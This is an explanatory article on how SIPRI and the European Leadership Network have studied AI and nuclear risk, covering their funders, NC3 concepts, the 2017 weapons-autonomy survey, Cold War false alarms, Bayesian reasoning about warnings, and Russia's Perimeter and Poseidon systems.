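# SIPRI and European Leadership Network studies of AI and nuclear risk

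## The two institutes and the nuclear terms they use

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the European Leadership Network (ELN) both study, among other subjects, how artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear war more or less likely. In 2017, SIPRI published a survey of autonomy in weapon systems and won funding for a project on AI and nuclear forces. The ELN, a network of European political, military and diplomatic figures with staff in London and Berlin, began studying new technologies and nuclear decisions in 2021.

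Nuclear-armed states relied on automation long before the current interest in AI, because a missile fired from one continent at another takes roughly half an hour to arrive. They use machines to detect an attack and partly automated systems to relay the warning. Software that learns from data could make that warning faster and more accurate, but it could also introduce new kinds of error or help one side find and destroy the other's weapons.

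### A research institute and a network

Swedish Prime Minister Tage Erlander suggested a peace research institute in 1964 to commemorate his country's 150 years of unbroken peace. A royal commission led by the politician and diplomat Alva Myrdal drew up the plan, and the Swedish Parliament established SIPRI as an independent foundation on 1 July 1966, according to the institute's account of its origins. The commission wanted applied research on armaments and their control, in constant exchange with more theoretical work. SIPRI says it now has about 100 people and gets a substantial part of its funding from an annual Swedish government grant. It works from open sources, which limits its research on this topic because states publish very little about how their nuclear forces use software.

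The ELN began as a campaign among senior politicians. It dates its founding to 2011 and says it was inspired by Barack Obama's 2009 speech in Prague, which called for multilateral nuclear disarmament. *The European Leadership Network* (2011), a short notice in the journal *Cadmus*, gives the start as June 2010 and describes a partnership between a British cross-party group of parliamentarians and the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. Des Browne, British defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, co-founded the network and became chair of its board. Its original name ended in "for Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation". The ELN has since widened its agenda to include unintended war and new military technologies, and says it has over 450 past, present and future leaders as members.

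SIPRI's authority rests on data and on reports by its own specialists, though it also holds workshops and makes recommendations. The ELN publishes research too, but it lists advocacy among its methods. One strand of its project on new technologies is a campaign to get its recommendations adopted by states and in multilateral forums, as the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and new technologies 2024* sets out. The ELN is also small. Its income for the year to February 2025 was about £1.27 million, all from donations and legacies, according to the Charity Commission's *European Leadership Network* entry in the public register for England and Wales.

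Vincent Boulanin, who worked on emerging technologies, and Lora Saalman, then head of SIPRI's China programme, led the institute's first project on AI and nuclear weapons. They co-wrote its final report in 2020 with Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson. Vladislav Chernavskikh, Jules Palayer, Su and Wilfred Wan wrote most of a second round of papers, from 2024. Wan directs SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme, which shares the subject with a programme on the governance of AI. Alice Saltini was the ELN's main author on AI in nuclear command. Rishi Paul, a senior policy fellow there, wrote with Ganna Pogrebna about human bias in nuclear decisions.

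### Who paid

The main projects had three funders. The first was Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, which gave SIPRI $400,000 in 2017 for 30 months of work on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability. The grant was one of eight chosen from 50 proposals, according to the foundation's announcement, *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*. In September 2024 Carnegie made SIPRI a second grant, for 24 months, to examine how AI in conventional forces might create pressure to use nuclear weapons.

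The German Federal Foreign Office funded SIPRI's 2025 studies of how to govern AI in nuclear forces, and has backed the ELN's work on new technologies since a joint workshop in March 2021. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance supported the ELN project behind Saltini (2023), *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the ELN $1,172,000 in 2023 through its peace and security programme, but it describes those grants as support for dialogue over Russia, Ukraine and the West, not for work on AI. Two of these three funders are governments with nuclear policies of their own to defend, which complicates any claim that the studies changed officials' minds.

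### Nine arsenals and the path to a launch order

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. These five are known as the P5. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel are outside the treaty. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so SIPRI's first project covered eight states instead of the nine originally announced.

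The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the SIPRI figures in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

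Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the usual name for the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on the order. In outline, satellites and radars pick up something that may be a missile, and software and operators work out what it is and where it is heading. Officers send an assessment, with options for a response, to whoever holds the authority to use nuclear weapons. If that person decides to fire, the order goes to missile, submarine or bomber crews, who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

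The details of NC3 systems vary between countries and are largely secret. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the meaning of the term varies too. In China it refers primarily to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making, force direction and force management. Chinese and American officials who promise to keep AI out of NC3 may therefore be promising different things.

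A false positive is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a false negative is a failure to warn of one that is. The standard example of a false positive is from 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. Designers cannot simply eliminate both errors, because with the same sensors and analysis, a system tuned to miss nothing will raise more false alarms.

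### Stability, second strikes and the pressure to fire early

Most of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons concerns strategic stability. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, acknowledge that the term has many definitions and choose a narrow one with two parts. These are crisis stability, the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability, the absence of any incentive to build up a nuclear force. Five years later Su, Wan and colleagues used the same wording.

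Both parts depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land serve this purpose because they are hard for an enemy to find. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability by targeting an adversary's military forces, including its nuclear weapons and their command systems. These attacks can be nuclear or conventional. A conventional missile can destroy a launcher if it is accurate enough and has good enough information about its target.

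Suppose country A has 100 warheads on land, and country B could destroy 95 of them in one strike, then shoot down most of the remaining five in flight. In a crisis, A has a reason to fire before it loses its force, and B, knowing this, has a reason to strike first, so there is no crisis stability. There is no arms race stability either, because in quieter years A will want more missiles, or missiles that B cannot find, and B will want to keep its advantage. If A also had two submarines that B could not track, A could wait in a crisis, and B would gain little by attacking.

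Boulanin and colleagues supplement their definition of stability with that of the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, who describes it as states' confidence that no adversary could undermine their deterrent. On this definition, a state's beliefs about an adversary matter as much as what the adversary can do, because the state can lose confidence before any weapon has changed.

A state that doubts its second strike may adopt launch on warning, a posture in which it can fire its missiles after detecting an attack and before the attack lands. Launch under attack is similar but usually implies firmer evidence that the attack is real. Either posture protects the missiles but leaves people less time to check the warning. High alert makes such a launch physically possible, though no one can tell from a warhead count what a leader would do. Fear of missing an attack pushes a state toward launch on warning,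 but under that posture a false alarm can lead to a nuclear launch.

### How a war becomes nuclear

Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, describe nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict intensifying or expanding past a threshold that at least one side considers critical, and ending in nuclear use. They distinguish three kinds of escalation by what the escalating state intended.

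Deliberate escalation is intended, as when a government losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to force its enemy to stop. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state takes an action without expecting it to escalate the conflict. For example, it might bomb a command post to win a conventional battle, unaware that the post also serves the enemy's nuclear missiles. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised action, such as a leader retaliating after a faulty early-warning system falsely reports an attack.

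The boundaries between these terms are not always clear. A leader who fires on a false alarm, for example, intends to fire but is acting on wrong information. The definition of inadvertent escalation has also broadened. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues took theirs from the political scientist Barry Posen, who used the term for escalation that is an unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war. Chernavskikh and Palayer's definition covers any action whose escalatory effect the state failed to foresee, probably because it crossed a rival's threshold. This makes it easier to include cyber operations and other acts short of war.

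Thresholds differ from state to state. China has declared that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Russia and the United States reserve the option of using them first against a broad range of threats, including non-nuclear ones. Geography also matters. Missiles between India and Pakistan have short flight times, which leaves leaders less time to judge a warning, but fallout on their own territory gives them a reason to hold back.

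### Automation, autonomy and learning machines

The term "AI" is used for quite different machines, which causes much confusion in this field. Automation, in the ordinary sense, means that a machine carries out fixed steps set by people. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with the environment. Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers supply examples and the program derives its own rules from them. Autonomy doesn't require machine learning, and some machine-learning programs only label photographs for an analyst.

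A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 about what they called narrow AI, software that performs a discrete task and works reliably only for that task and in its intended setting. An LLM does not fit this description well, because one model can summarise a cable, write code or suggest a military option. The 2020 study is therefore a better guide to image recognition and autonomous vehicles than to chatbots used by military staff. SIPRI's 2025 work does cover LLMs, partly because there have been few nuclear crises and so there is little historical data for training a more specialised system.

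### Where AI can enter

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish three areas, including NC3, in which military AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Su, Wan and colleagues divide the possible uses of AI in NC3 into strategic warning, targeting that adapts to new information, and decision support, in which software gathers and analyses data and may recommend an action to the decision-maker.

AI can also be used in the delivery vehicle. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Such AI affects how a weapon travels and navigates, and a human may still have decided to launch it.

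The remaining area is outside nuclear forces and covers conventional weapons, cyber operations and the software that advises commanders in a conventional war. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) gives the example of AI that improves both the guidance of long-range conventional missiles and the tracking of mobile nuclear launchers, which would threaten a second strike without any change to either side's nuclear weapons. Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment, which specialists call entanglement, so the boundary between them is blurred in practice. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Chernavskikh and Palayer imagine an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports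 both kinds of force. The attacker may want only a conventional advantage, but the state that loses the system could respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

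## SIPRI's survey of autonomy in weapon systems, 2017

SIPRI studied autonomy in conventional weapons before it turned to nuclear forces. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) asked what military machines could already do without human input, what drove or slowed further autonomy, and where the technology came from.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) was intended mainly for diplomats. Since 2013, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, had been discussing "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Nineteen states wanted a pre-emptive ban, as did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Most others said they were not ready to consider one. Some had asked for more research into the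 concepts and the technology, according to SIPRI's 2016 primer with the same main title. The German, Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the one-year study.

### The dataset

Boulanin and Verbruggen read the technical literature, interviewed experts and reviewed military research in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. They also built a dataset of military systems with at least one autonomous function. It covered systems in use or under development in China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

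By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 unarmed and 11 of unclear status. The systems included 221 aircraft. Boulanin and Verbruggen included unarmed machines because armed forces could later fit them with weapons.

The information came from open sources such as trade guides, company websites, press reports and YouTube videos. The researchers looked for three independent sources on each system but often could not find them, so they graded the reliability of each entry with a colour code. They left out guided missiles and torpedoes, which would have needed a study of their own. The dataset is therefore a sample, and its proportions do not represent the world's arsenals. Some information was unavailable, including the classified rules that many weapons use to rank their targets.

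Readers have sometimes overstated the total. For example, a briefing by the United Nations Association in Britain, UNA-UK (2018), gave it as "at least 381 autonomous systems". Many of the 381 were remotely controlled machines that could perform some functions, such as landing, by themselves.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that every autonomous machine senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. Sensors collect data, and software interprets it, often by looking for patterns that match stored examples. Control software then selects an action, and motors, wings or weapons carry it out.

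Systems differ most in the deciding step. A landmine follows a single rule and explodes if the weight on it falls within a set range. A robot vacuum cleaner may also follow fixed rules, but it can hold a map of the room to keep track of places its sensors cannot currently see. More elaborate software compares the likely results of several actions and picks the one that best serves a goal. The European Meteor air-to-air missile does this when it calculates the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target that a person has already chosen.

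Some programs choose at random between possible actions, which can save a great deal of calculation. The same input can then produce different behaviour, so engineers rarely use them in weapons or nuclear systems.

The difficulty of building autonomy depends on the task and the environment. Programmers need a task they can state mathematically and surroundings they can map or model in advance. Air and sea contain few obstacles, so a drone can cross an ocean more easily than a vehicle can cross a city. An enemy makes any environment harder by trying to deceive the sensors or jam the signals.

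### Counting functions instead of weapons

Governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, so two delegations could use the phrase for different machines. The United States defined it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which some air-defence guns can do. The British definition required a machine capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which excludes those guns and probably everything else in service in 2017.

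Boulanin and Verbruggen avoided the dispute by treating autonomy as a property of particular functions. A drone may navigate by itself while a person controls its weapon, and this division may change during a mission. They sorted the functions in their dataset into five areas, and one system could appear in several.

| Function | Systems with some autonomy | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Following a route, homing, taking off and landing |
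| Targeting | 154 | Finding, tracking, ranking and sometimes attacking targets |
| Intelligence | 56 | Detecting explosives, intruders or gunfire; making maps |
| Interoperability | 55 | Sharing data, moving in formation, following soldiers |
| Health management | 42 | Recharging, refuelling, detecting faults |

Most of the legal and ethical concern is about targeting. Of the 154 systems in that group, 50 helped an operator who decided whether to fire, and 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Another 31 assisted operators, but the researchers could not establish whether the systems could also fire by themselves. The remaining 24 were not known to be armed and passed information about targets to others.

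### Why target recognition is brittle

Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s and still worked on the same principle in 2017. The software compares sensor data with a stored signature for each type of target. It typically identifies a tank by its shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. It is reliable in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rise significantly when the weather worsens or the scene becomes cluttered. It also does not assess context, so a weapon that recognises a radar cannot detect whether civilians are standing beside it.

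Machine learning offered a way to improve this, because engineers would no longer have to write each signature themselves. But the training examples must cover many backgrounds and weather conditions, and armed forces often classify the data. Engineers also struggle to explain how a neural network, the kind of program behind most recent progress, turns its input into its output, and they cannot be sure how it will respond to data unlike its training examples.

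Boulanin and Verbruggen cite two experiments that exposed this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) showed that changes too small for people to see could make vision software mislabel a picture completely, for example by taking a lion for a library. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced images that meant nothing to people but that software classified as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. An enemy would have good reason to look for such errors.

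Testing does not fully solve the problem, because no one can test a complex machine in every situation it might encounter. If the machine continues to learn in service, engineers have to test it again each time it changes. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found machine learning used for target recognition only in experiments, and thought it unlikely to be used in deployed weapons in the near future.

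### The Phalanx gun as an example

Phalanx is an American gun system that protects ships against incoming missiles at close range. When its radar detects an object, the software checks the object's speed and whether its predicted path will hit the ship. Phalanx fires only at objects that are on a threatening path and within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. If several objects qualify, close-in systems of this type generally attack the most imminent threat first.

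Of the five functions, Phalanx is autonomous only in targeting, since the ship carries it. Its decisions resemble the landmine's more than the Meteor's because it applies preset conditions and does not identify an object in any fuller sense. Close-in systems seldom carry the electronic equipment that recognises friendly aircraft. Few things at sea move like a missile, which makes targets easier to distinguish. Centurion, a related land-based weapon, engages only projectiles in the air, while Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target.

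The crew acts as a "human on the loop", meaning that it supervises the weapon and can stop it but need not approve each shot. A "human in the loop" must approve each shot before the weapon fires. Larger air-defence systems such as the American Patriot can switch between the two modes, depending on how close the threat is.

### Which weapons fire by themselves, and who has them

At least 89 countries had automatic air-defence systems, and 63 had more than one type. The United States had produced 11 different systems and Russia 8. The technology originated in the Second World War.

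Active protection systems do the same job for armoured vehicles. All 17 models in the dataset, from nine producing countries, were designed to complete an interception without human approval. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. The crew of a manned vehicle can switch the system off, but they have no time to judge an individual shot.

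Robotic sentry guns were much rarer. The survey found only three models, from Israel and South Korea. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, all its users had chosen that mode.

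Loitering weapons were the only offensive type in the dataset known to choose and attack targets autonomously. A loitering weapon is a drone that circles over an area, finds a target and dives into it. Operators steered most models remotely, but four Israeli models could complete an attack on their own: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. People set the area, the flying time and the category of target in advance. The fully autonomous mode seemed reserved for attacks on air-defence radars. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in the loop when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started developing autonomous loitering weapons and then cancelled the work, partly because of the controversy over targeting.

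Armed forces had thus let machines decide when to fire mostly where people were too slow and the targets were easy to define. The British Rapier air-defence system takes six seconds from detection to launch. An intercontinental missile leaves a government far more time, so speed is a weaker argument for automating nuclear retaliation, though the argument gets stronger as flight times shorten.

### Supervision that fails

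Human supervision does not guarantee a safe outcome. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had reportedly detected correctly that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was a warplane descending towards them.

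The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe research in which operators monitored a system less carefully the more reliable they thought it was, especially when they had other work to do. Vigilance can also fall after as little as 30 minutes. After two incidents in 2003 in which Patriot batteries fired on friendly forces, the general in charge described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes "of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better machines can therefore make supervision harder, because the supervisor intervenes less often and knows less about the situation when he has to.

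### Where the technology came from

Civilian companies led innovation in autonomy, according to the survey. Boulanin and Verbruggen named Alphabet, Amazon and Baidu, along with car makers developing self-driving vehicles, such as Toyota. Arms manufacturers spent far less on research but remained necessary, because armed forces could rarely use commercial products without modifying them and technology companies often had little interest in military contracts.

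The United States had the most visible military research programme, and was the only one of the eleven states whose strategy documents officially made autonomy central to future military strength. Its "Third Offset Strategy", published in 2015, aimed to preserve its lead over Russia and China through new technology, above all AI and autonomy. The survey cites Kashin and Raska (2017), who reported that Moscow planned to develop similar technology on a smaller scale and to offset American conventional strength with a wide array of strategic and tactical nuclear weapons. The Russian plan takes up only a few lines of the survey, but it is an early sign of how AI in conventional forces could affect nuclear policy.

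### Reception, and the war since 2022

SIPRI presented the findings at a side event during the governmental experts' meeting in Geneva, according to its newsletter, *Autonomous weapons, 3D printing and missile technology, Dakar International Forum, and more* (2017). Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the diplomats to stop arguing about "full" autonomy and examine how autonomy in specific functions changes human control. They also wanted the talks to cover swarms and intelligence processing, and to use real weapons as case studies.

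The survey's functional approach had precedents. The International Committee of the Red Cross had already defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research had taken a similar line in 2014. The survey contributed evidence that people with different views could use. In *Autonomous Decision-Making*, an article in the defence trade press, Hawser (2017) read it as casting doubt on the feared rise of fully autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots lists the report among its resources as *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. The Dutch peace organisation PAX published its own survey, *Where to draw the line* (2017), in the same month as SIPRI's, with more emphasis on the trend towards machines that select and attack targets. The article and the campaign listing show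 that the report was useful to journalists and advocates, but they are weaker evidence of influence than a change in any government's position would be.

Boulanin and Verbruggen expected armed forces to adopt autonomy slowly, in small steps. They thought only a drastic change in global security and a major war between modern militaries could speed this up significantly. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 started such a war, but PAX's *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021) had already described ten examples from what it called a new generation of weapons, then entering service. Loitering weapons have also attracted closer study since the invasion. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) documented the technology, development and use of 24 models from around the world. SIPRI's count of four is not comparable because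 it included only models able to complete an attack alone.

The survey's account of AI is its most outdated part. In 2017 speech software could recognise words but not work out what people were talking about, and Boulanin and Verbruggen treated this as a basic obstacle to cooperation between soldiers and machines. LLMs have largely removed that obstacle, but their progress with language does not show that a weapon can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian through smoke or when someone is trying to fool it.

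Outsiders also still struggle to establish what a given weapon does. Michel Goya, a historian and former French colonel whom Boulanin interviewed, observed that soldiers prefer technology they can see, and autonomy is hidden in software. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update may remove the need for approval.

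## SIPRI's 2019–2020 project: where AI could enter nuclear forces

SIPRI next turned to nuclear forces, and again looked at functions instead of whole weapons. Its two-year project, "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability", ended with the June 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues. Two technical chapters explain what machine learning and autonomous machines could do in a nuclear force, how the machines might fail, and how much progress eight states had made with them. The rest covers the effects on strategic stability and ways to reduce the risk.

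### How the researchers worked

SIPRI invited AI specialists, arms control practitioners and scholars of nuclear strategy to workshops on Europe and North America in Stockholm in May 2018, on East Asia in Beijing in September 2018, and on South Asia in Colombo in February 2019. A workshop in New York brought the regions together, and SIPRI held further events in Geneva and Seoul. The researchers found much of the earlier writing on the subject too abstract and too Western. They expected AI's effect on nuclear risk to vary by region.

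Each regional workshop led to a volume of essays. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) collected the views of 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. Saalman edited the East Asian volume later that year, and Topychkanov the South Asian one in 2020. Most contributors to the first volume were more concerned that armed forces would overlook the limits of ordinary software than about machines that learn to resist human control, which they thought policymakers should not worry about. Some feared that states would lower their safety standards to keep ahead of rivals.

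For the final report, Boulanin and colleagues combined findings from the workshops with data on the eight declared nuclear-armed states. They used official strategies, budgets, company announcements and press reports to examine what each government wanted from military AI and what its forces had adopted. They warn that states hide technical details and may exaggerate or play down their progress. "AI" also covers such different systems that no single description fits a whole country.

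### False alarms in the cold war

The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of their nuclear forces in the 1960s. Computers helped them transmit launch orders, plan the refuelling of bombers in flight, and target and guide missiles. Both countries adopted launch on warning, so they also wanted machines that could detect an attack quickly and leave leaders more time to decide. But the sensors and computer chips of the period were poor, and both sides had false alarms.

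On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts falsely showed a massive Soviet strike because a software simulation of one had somehow got into the live warning display. The missile force received a preliminary warning, and the interceptor aircraft defending North America went on alert. Senior officers then checked the raw data from satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

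The American system failed again on 3 June 1980. This time the number of missiles on the display kept changing, which was a reason to doubt the warning. Missile and bomber crews went on alert until officers had checked the raw data. Investigators traced the fault to a single computer chip.

Petrov had less evidence. At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko system showed five missiles coming from the United States. He and his team compared the warning with other intelligence but could not establish whether it was real. He still reported a false alarm, because he knew the system's weaknesses and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

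People later credited Petrov with saving the world from nuclear war. The claim is hard to test because he supervised the warning system but had no authority to launch, and his superiors could also have doubted the alarm. But they would have had less time to question it, and an experienced officer would already have endorsed it.

### How much one warning proves

An example with invented numbers shows why even a very good sensor leaves room for doubt. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 before the sensor reports anything. The sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and when there is no attack, it gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time.

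In 10 million such cases there will be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor will detect 999 of them. There will also be 9,999,000 cases without an attack, and the sensor will raise a false alarm in 9,999 of these. So only 999 of its 10,998 warnings will be real, or about 9 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack | warning) = (0.0001 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

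A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first one's, but adds nothing if both make the same errors.

| Evidence of an attack | Real attacks, per 10 million cases | False alarms, per 10 million cases | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 999 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 998 | 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 998 | about 1,000 | 50% |
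| Two sensors with identical errors | 999 | 9,999 | 9% |

Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If the single sensor detected 99.99 per cent of attacks instead of 99.9, the chance that a warning meant a real attack would still be only about 9 per cent. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, that chance would rise to 50 per cent.

The starting probability matters just as much. In a severe crisis, officers might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm sounds. The same warning from the same sensor would then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack, so a false alarm is most convincing when leaders already fear an attack.

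In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the display against raw data that did not share its fault. Machine learning could make such checks less useful without anyone noticing. Two programs that read different sensors may still make the same mistakes if engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

### The Perimeter system

American and Soviet planners kept people in charge of launch decisions because they did not trust the machines. They considered giving automation more control in two situations: missile defence, where people might have no time to respond, and an attack that killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation.

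For this second case the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter in 1985. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand. Boulanin and colleagues describe its logic, following the journalist David Hoffman, as a series of conditions:

1. Someone has switched the system on.
2. A nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
3. The system has no communications link to the war room of the General Staff.

If the link still worked, the system did nothing, on the assumption that the leaders were alive. If all three conditions held, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

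On this account, people in the bunker still had to decide whether to launch, so Perimeter was not fully automatic. In their table on Russia, however, Boulanin and colleagues describe it as a system for the "automated launch of a nuclear strike". The difference matters because a machine that transfers launch authority to duty officers can fail without causing a launch if they refuse to fire.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret until the Cold War ended, so the system could not deter an enemy that did not know about it. Its reported purpose makes more sense as reassurance for the Soviet side. A leader who was sure that retaliation would follow an attack had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

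The conditions also protected against a simple fault, since a false report of an explosion would have no effect while the link to Moscow worked. But they were not fully independent, because one nuclear explosion could cut communications while the leaders were still alive, and the system would treat the loss of contact as evidence that they were dead.

The United States chose not to build an equivalent because it feared a malfunction. It did develop rockets that, like Perimeter's, could broadcast recorded launch orders if normal communications failed. Russian media have reported upgrades to Perimeter, but Boulanin and colleagues found it impossible to tell whether these involved AI.

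### Early warning and surveillance

Machine learning is good at finding patterns in data, so Boulanin and colleagues saw particular promise in early warning and surveillance. A drone could analyse its own images and report unusual movements of troops or weapons. Other software could search large, mixed collections of intelligence for connections that analysts had missed. It might also predict when an adversary was about to deploy or use nuclear weapons, which would give commanders more time.

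Autonomy would put sensors in more places. Uncrewed vessels can stay at sea for months, reach depths that are dangerous for people, and operate in large numbers because they can be fairly cheap. Most nuclear-armed states were developing vehicles that could search for submarines.

The main difficulty is the lack of training data. A program that recognises cars may need millions of pictures of cars, but no one has a recording of a large nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations. They could make artificial examples with a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs in which one produces fakes and the other tries to detect them. Boulanin and colleagues thought this could help train target-recognition software. For early warning, though, artificial attacks would still reflect the designers' assumptions about how a war would start.

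Rare events also make it hard to judge whether such software works. With the odds in the example above, a program that always reported "no attack" would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but would miss every real attack.

The weaknesses SIPRI described in 2017 apply here too, since the software is still brittle and hard to explain. An adversary could deceive the sensors or corrupt the examples the software learns from (data poisoning). Petrov also relied on something outside the data, his idea of how a sensible enemy would start a war. Programmers could write a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but an enemy who learned of the rule could start with five.

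### Command and control

Boulanin and colleagues expected much less change in nuclear command and control, at least in the near term. States had already automated a good deal of it. Further automation would not need machine learning, because rules written by programmers would be enough, and engineers can inspect such rules.

Nuclear organisations are also slow to change their equipment. In 2016 a US government audit found that American forces still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations. The Department of Defense said the system "still works". The department reportedly replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019.

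Most nuclear experts agreed that machine learning should stay out of launch decisions even if the technology improved. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, disagreed. In an August 2019 article, they argued for an American "Dead Hand" and called for a fully automated command system based on machine learning. They assumed that a machine could be more dependable than leaders under extreme time pressure. Critics could answer that such a machine would face the same shortage of real examples as any warning system, and that no one could test it under the conditions it was meant for.

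More modest uses were easier to defend. Software could detect cyberattacks on the command network, resist jamming or help planners manage crews and equipment. Long-endurance drones could do the job of the old signal rockets by carrying messages if satellites failed.

Machine learning could also help an attacker fake a voice or video message ordering a launch, or ordering crews not to respond to an attack. Crews have procedures for checking that an order is genuine, so a convincing fake should not be enough to cause a launch. Leaders have no such check on the news reports, intelligence and expert opinion they rely on, so false material there could be harder to catch.

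### Delivery and the Poseidon drone

Ballistic missiles already fly to their targets without human help. Crewed bombers and submarines also operate largely on their own after launch, because an enemy could intercept or jam their communications. Machine learning could therefore improve delivery without changing who decides to fire, by helping a missile navigate more precisely or keep going when jamming cuts its link to the operator. Several countries were exploring its use to control hypersonic vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

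Uncrewed bombers would be a larger change. Drones can stay in the air far longer than a crew could, and in 2018 a solar-powered Airbus drone flew for 26 days. Boulanin and colleagues also point out that a government can call back drones but not most missiles, so it could send a drone on patrol in a crisis and postpone the decision to attack.

That advantage depends on communications, which the best-known nuclear drone would largely lack. Poseidon, the Russian underwater drone also called Status-6, runs on a nuclear reactor and became publicly known through a Russian television report in 2015. It can reportedly travel 10,000 kilometres, descend to 1,000 metres and reach 56 knots. At that speed the full distance would take about four days, so it would be of little use for a surprise attack, but it would avoid missile defences by approaching underwater.

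Poseidon needs autonomy mainly because no one can steer a vehicle remotely over such distances in deep water. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the value of such a weapon more to its endurance and reach than to sophisticated software. But a navigation error would be harder to correct, and an order from Moscow harder to reverse, than with an aircraft in radio contact.

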